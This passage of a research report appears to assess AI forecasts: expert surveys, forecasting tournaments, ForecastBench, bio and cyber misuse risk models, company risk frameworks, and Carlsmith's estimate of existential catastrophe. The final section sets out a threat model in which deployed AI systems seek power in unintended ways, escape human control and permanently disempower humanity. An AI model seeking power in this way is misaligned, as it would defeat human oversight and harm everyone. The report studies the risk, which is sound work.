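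The resemblance to failed predictions doesn't depend on that column, but it is weaker than it sounds. Only predictions with early dates have had time to fail, so a collection of failures will always leave out predictions with later dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) reports that when Donald Michie polled attendees at a London lecture series in 1972, most thought, correctly, that human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. Recent experts also haven't kept the date a constant number of years away. AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

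### What the answers do measure

A survey with biased wording can still measure change if the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the labour date 48 years earlier. AI Impacts had added four conferences and journals to its sample, but researchers who published in them held similar views to those from the original two, so the shift reflects a real change of opinion. It happened within fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT, whereas the HLMI date had moved by only one year in the previous six. This is good evidence of how researchers reacted to ChatGPT, but not of whether they had been too slow to revise their forecasts before or overreacted afterwards.

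Large surveys are also useful for measuring how much experts disagree. In Adamczewski's merged analysis, the middle half of respondents' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. A government that plans around "experts expect 2047" would miss that a quarter of them consider it almost impossible by then and another quarter consider it more likely than not. Surveying more people can make the estimate of the average more precise, as happened in 2023, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement among them.

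Forecasters can give a checkable date only for an event that is measured. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI system would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, all three groups gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. Those forecasts can be scored within months of being made.

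## Tournament forecasts scored against outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, three years before it began surveying its panel. The 169 participants forecast the risks to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, along with many nearer events whose outcomes would show how accurate they were. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

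### How the tournament worked

About half the participants were superforecasters. The others were experts, mostly working on one of these risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Everyone first made forecasts alone. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion.

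Most tournaments reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored soon enough to reward the people who made them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock described this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), shortly before the tournament. They wrote that feedback on such questions comes too slowly, and that it is hard to find near-term events that indicate how the questions will turn out. The institute therefore promised accuracy prizes only for questions about 2024 and 2030. It also paid for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

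For later dates, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, but only the second answer counted toward the score. Someone who thought extinction was 10% likely, but correctly guessed that superforecasters would say 0.4%, would score well. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting events. But if the whole group makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards whoever predicts that mistake.

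### Both groups underestimated AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
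| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Mean** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions that all came out "yes", the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

An earlier contest had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Both contests included the MATH benchmark, so their results aren't fully independent.

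The experts' AI forecasts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters' because the experts were more optimistic about technology in general, not because they understood AI better. They expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The tournament had too few questions to tell whether general optimism explains the experts' better results on AI.

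### Four questions with one cause

The four AI outcomes were also not independent. All of them depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that was likely to get all four wrong.

We can calculate how much this matters by treating each group as a single forecaster. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts', so the results would favour the experts by a factor of 65. Suppose instead that all four had a single cause, so that any AI good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the factor would be less than 4.

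The true factor is probably between these extremes. Even a forecaster who is well calibrated over a lifetime will sometimes get a whole cluster of related questions wrong. The results are good evidence that participants underestimated language models between 2022 and 2025, but much weaker evidence that they will underestimate AI in the next decade or that experts will continue to forecast more accurately.

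### Simple rules against skilled people

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well on such questions, but it would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of questions and doesn't show which method works best for AI.

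Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. A median works well when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. On the AI benchmarks, most participants' forecasts were too low, and no method of combining them could have corrected this because few participants expected scores as high as the actual ones.

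### Does accuracy identify who is right about extinction?

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
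| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| A catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median superforecaster said 1% and the median expert across all fields said 6%.

Different expectations about AGI explain only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% without that assumption to 1% with it, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. This reduced the ratio between the experts' median and the superforecasters' from about nine to six.

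When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. So neither side can cite its record in this tournament as support for its view of extinction risk. Accuracy and beliefs about risk may still be related, because accuracy on thirty-eight questions, several of them about hydrogen or carbon capture, is a noisy measure of how well someone understands AI, and that noise could hide a real correlation.

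The participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, according to a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. If both groups give an event the same probability, its outcome can't favour either of them, so even a thousand such questions wouldn't show which group forecasts better. A useful test needs a near-term event on which they disagree, and the tournament found few.

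One candidate is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. (It will also depend on one man's opinion.)

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, correlated with beliefs about risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views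 more than insight.

Participants barely changed their minds over four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome won't embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

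Participants offered more mundane reasons in the comments under the announcement. They had to argue in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took over a week. Commenters also cited dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The difference in expertise between the groups could also be small. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with.

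How the question is asked may affect estimates even more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

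### Scoring the expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to get answers sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, who are computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute plans to continue the surveys until 2028. Because many of the same people return, it can check who was accurate on early questions and then see what those people predict on later ones. The tournament tried this too, but with fewer questions about AI.

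One early result was another underestimate. In November and December 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

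A reader objected that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's score has a 95% interval of about 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' forecast of 14%. The problems also change every quarter, and the best score tends to come from a model that had a lucky run or an easy set. The median forecast was wrong under the question's own rules, but it is unclear by how much AI's programming ability had exceeded it.

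The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are a better test, because past data provide an obvious baseline. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

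The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every 216 days. The table shows what a simple extrapolation from the opening date would have given. METR calculated these doubling times for the 50% horizon, but it finds very similar trends at 80%.

| Forecast | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 hours |
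| METR's trend since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.8 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 88.6 days | 11.0 hours |

The median expert therefore expected slower growth than METR's slowest trend. Experts may have had good reasons, such as expecting companies to run short of computing power, but so far the trend lines look more accurate. METR's November update reportedly gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is a tenth to a fifth of that, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Astra's 80% horizon is four to eight hours. This estimate is rough, and METR has changed its tasks since the panel answered, so the institute may have to decide which set to use for scoring.

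Panelists have raised their longer-term forecasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. These revisions are in the direction that the earlier errors would suggest, but nobody will be able to score the forecasts for many years, and even then, whether AI's impact has reached level 8 will be a matter of opinion.

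### AI systems as forecasters

If people underestimate AI progress, perhaps AI systems can forecast it better. The main evidence on their general forecasting skill comes from the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which uses questions about future events so that no model could have seen the answers in training. At first, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the models.

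The gap then narrowed fairly steadily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation put parity in late 2026. In February 2026 LEAP published forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, with medians of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

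In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity, which is about what the straight line predicted. The best system was from Cassi AI. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the test comparing that system's accuracy with the superforecasters', so the data are compatible with equal skill and also with a modest difference either way. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead, so LEAP's question about beating the superforecasters remains open.

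Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and AI systems are now answering different ones. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters, who face the same current questions as the AI systems, have won every quarterly contest by a wide margin.

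*AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes some of the questions for being about matters such as the ratings of professional chess players. Half of the score comes from questions that the institute generates from regularly updated data. A program that quickly looks up past values has an advantage on these. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often require judgement about new events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on this second half for the first time.

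That result is less impressive than it sounds, because entrants receive the market's current price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it after correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so, but a program that copied the price would have done about as well as either.

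ForecastBench adds very little so far on long-range questions about AI. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. In the tournament, accuracy over a few years didn't distinguish the two sides of the dispute about 2100, and accuracy over a few weeks is even further removed from that dispute. Language models are also trained on what people write about AI's future, so their agreement with human forecasters would not be independent evidence.

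A test closer to this report's subject gave poor results on timing. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with questions based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. On advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a described result would be achieved by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have been right 57% of the time.

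The models also predicted later dates for advances than the actual ones, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. This resembles the error people made about AI benchmarks, but part of it comes from the test's design. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. A sensible guess could therefore be years too late but at most about seven months too early. The set also excludes advances that scientists expected in that period but failed to make, so the test could not measure whether the models were too optimistic about them.

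## Forecasts of AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks

The extinction forecasts in the 2022 tournament had few checkable near-term consequences. Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks are easier to break into steps. For AI to help an amateur cause an epidemic, for example, it has to provide accurate biological information, and the amateur has to be able to use that information in a laboratory. Researchers have tested both steps, and forecasters predicted both results.

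### A milestone that came years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

Participants then estimated the risk again, supposing that AI had each of thirteen hypothetical abilities. One was matching a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI could do this in early 2026. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

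Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this milestone until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second milestone, on long written questions about biological threats.

The survey doesn't support the conclusion that the risk is now 1.5%. Someone who held both median beliefs, that the risk was 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reached the milestone, can have given the milestone at most a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. People answering the question therefore had to imagine a surprising result. Such a result on one test would suggest that AI was ahead of expectations in other ways too, so the extra 1.2 percentage points don't isolate the effect of skill at virology.

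A later survey by the institute suggests that people were less alarmed by the real event than by the imagined one. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists at least four months after o3's result. The respondents' median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. They were not necessarily the same people as in the first group, and some may not have known about o3. Still, if the first group's answers had been a good guide to how people would react, the second group's median should have been well above 0.3%.

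The outcome in 2028 will hardly help to show which forecast is more accurate, because a year without such an epidemic would favour a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of only 1.01.

The first survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Governments may find this comparison useful, but it cannot be tested directly because at most one of the two situations will occur.

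### Testing novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the knowledge language models provide helps novices do laboratory work in practice. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

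The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

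The trial had so few successes that it was a weak test of uplift, the improvement that AI access brings. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The claim that language models don't double the odds has therefore not passed what Mayo calls a severe test.

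Hong and colleagues also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Other results also suggest modest help. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

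### How the trial's forecasters did

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 participants to predict the success rates before they knew the results. The last column shows each group's second median divided by its first.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

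The trial provides little evidence about uplift, but strong evidence against the forecasts for the group with language models. If the true success rate had been 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur in about one in a million trials. If it had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, this would still occur in only about one in 280. The internet group's five successes among 76 people are compatible with the overall forecast of 12% for that group.

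The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. But the virologists came closest on the ratio of the two rates, because their medians imply the smallest uplift, and uplift was the quantity that mattered for the debate about AI. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them.

Experts expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on the virology test, but they also expected it to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. Estimates of epidemic risk depend on both abilities, so we can't correct them simply by assuming that experts always underestimate progress.

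After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate would rise only to 0.7%. They may be right that laboratory skill is a small part of the danger, but such a trial can't show how skill translates into epidemics.

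### What the result means for later models

The trial can't put an upper limit on how much later models could help. Participants with access to models used o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Their participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. More practised users might have got more help from the same models.

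A higher score on a written or computer-based biology test is poor evidence, on its own, that a newer model would make a beginner competent in the lab. Novices with language models have been about four times as accurate on such tasks as novices without them. One of the available models had already matched a top team of virologists on the written test, but the group with access to it completed no more of the core work than the group without it.

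Some of the obstacles look temporary. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, but newer systems make such errors less often. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

This also makes it risky to extrapolate smoothly from a null result. Suppose nine in ten novices fail at one step. Help with all the other steps then makes almost no difference to the number who finish. If a later model gets people past that step, the help with the other steps immediately starts to matter too, and the completion rate could jump.

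Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect no such jump. Their median forecast is that 7% of the group with language models would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Among 77 people, 7% is five or six successes, compared with four in 2025, so a repeat of the same size couldn't show whether the success rate had risen to 7% or stayed the same. It could easily show that the forecast was too low if newer models turned out to be far more helpful.

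### How a test result becomes a risk level

AI companies can't wait for years of trials before each release, so they use rules to convert test results into risk levels. The table summarises the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for biology and cybersecurity.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
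| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Safeguards required | Before release | During development as well |

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached the level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides by "holistic judgment" whether the model has reached the level, and can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside assessments. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to make the model perform better.

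The thresholds are set before the results are known, which is good practice, but outsiders can't repeat the final judgement. The definitions are also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, objects that the High level for biology doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic used a threshold of fivefold uplift without stating the baseline. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold, as is a rise from 20% to 100%. In Hong's trial, a fivefold uplift in completing the core tasks would have meant a success rate of 33%. A fivefold uplift in growing cells would have been impossible, because 55% of the internet group succeeded at it.

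### When a level "cannot be ruled out"

Companies often apply a level without showing that a model has reached it. The same post quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a model lacks the capability, which can determine whether a company adds safeguards.

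Suppose a level applies to any AI that doubles a novice's success on a typical laboratory task. Hong's post-hoc estimate is that AI multiplies success by 1.42, with an interval that includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling). A company that requires proof of a doubling would not apply the level, while a company that applies it unless the evidence excludes a doubling would, and both would be using the data correctly. If the threshold were fivefold, neither company would apply the level, because 5 is well above the interval.

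Under the second rule, weaker evidence makes the level more likely to apply. A trial with ten people would have a much wider interval and would rule out even less. This rule is sensible for choosing safeguards, because failing to protect a dangerous model could do far more harm than protecting a harmless one. But it makes the levels a poor record of AI progress. A model can move up a level because it is more capable, or because the tests that used to show it was safe no longer can.

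OpenAI's recent cybersecurity classifications illustrate the difference between lacking the evidence to rule out a capability and claiming that a model has it. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. Reuters reported in August that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, named Astra as the company's first model at that level.

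Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not crossed CB-2. This judgment therefore depended on where Anthropic drew the line between significant help and help with new and worse weapons.

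A risk level combines measurement, forecast and precaution. The test scores behind it are measurements. The claim that a model would help a real attacker is a conditional forecast, since nobody has observed an attacker using it. Applying the level because nobody can rule out that possibility is a precaution. A year without attacks wouldn't show that the precaution was mistaken, because the safeguards are meant to prevent attacks.

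Companies also forecast which capability levels their models will reach. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the High level. OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached that level. If it can assign the level as a precaution, the forecast could come true even if no model has been shown to help a novice.

### Multiplying the steps of a cyber attack

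A risk level doesn't tell anyone how much damage to expect. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate this in dollars for nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine of the 20 authors did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Their basic equation is

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

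Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts by 10%, the success rate by half and the damage by 10%, the total more than doubles, to about $44 million. (These numbers are invented.)

Murray and colleagues divide each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' aims, and assume that an attack fails if any stage fails. The probability that an attack succeeds is therefore the product of the stage probabilities, each conditional on success at the stage before. With four stages at 50%, 50%, 40% and 50%, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. If the estimate for every stage is 10% too high, the result is 46% too high with four stages and 159% too high with ten.

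The team estimated the baseline, a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, from past incidents and industry data, and one expert reviewed each scenario. To estimate the effect of AI, they ranked the problems in two sets of security problems, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. Experts then estimated each quantity assuming that attackers had an AI able to solve every problem up to a given point in the ranking. The ransomware scenario for small companies alone required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. They gave their estimates, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then gave estimates again.

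Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities leading into it. The benchmark scores lead into the stages of the attack and the other factors, which lead into the total damage. The team uses Monte Carlo sampling, as in the AI 2027 models, but takes all the values in each run from one randomly chosen expert's ranges. This preserves the link between each expert's answers, since someone pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest.

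Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, which involved ransomware. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five invented experts. These simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once these estimates are multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

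With AI at the level of the best systems of late 2025, the model estimates that risk rises in seven of the nine scenarios and falls in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained the fall partly by saying that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the method. The baseline ranges had long tails of very high values, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lower the average even if the typical attack is no less harmful.

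Other people can rerun the benchmarks, the model's baseline rests partly on historical data, and one expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values. But nobody has data connecting a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success at a given stage, and the model relies on this connection to translate AI progress into risk. Agreement between human and simulated experts doesn't validate the connection, because both could be wrong. The model also leaves out defenders' responses and the safeguards on AI systems. Murray and colleagues state that readers shouldn't treat the results as a forecast.

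*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that expert judgement is justified because many AI risks have no precedent, and notes that nuclear regulators use it too. The argument is stronger for an engineered epidemic than for ransomware, which is common. A forecaster could in principle publish the risk model's predictions of ransomware attacks and losses each year and score them against the actual figures.

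Records of attacks are poor. Victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, attackers rarely report their failures, and ransom payments vary widely from year to year. A controlled experiment on a single stage of an attack, with some participants using AI and others not, would avoid most of these problems. Murray and colleagues prefer such experiments to expert estimates where feasible. However, nobody can run a realistic experiment on state espionage, and experiments can only test AI systems that already exist.

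## Probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, as Murray's model of cyber attacks does. Attackers have taken the steps in Murray's model many times, but the sequence Carlsmith considers, in which people build powerful AI systems, lose control of them and never regain it, has never happened. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%.

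He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so both extinction and a permanent loss of control can count. The 5% estimate excludes catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI.

### Six steps to 5%

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also model the world accurately enough to predict what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

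| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
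| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides for most of the numbers. For the third step, he expects developers to struggle to control a system's aims when they select it only by its behaviour. But he also expects testing to reveal many problems, and fifty years is a long time to work on the rest. For the fourth, he thinks smaller failures would probably come first and serve as a warning, though less cautious developers might carry on anyway. He admits he hasn't thought very much about the last step.

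Carlsmith's six probabilities are all judgements rather than measurements, and the only calculation is multiplying them together. He says the steps aren't stated precisely enough for a prediction market.

The result is very sensitive to these judgements. Lowering every number by ten points would make the product 1.6%, while raising every number by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, would make it 12.7%, about eight times as much. Yet few people could say whether their confidence in one of these claims is 40% or 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave about 1% and about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

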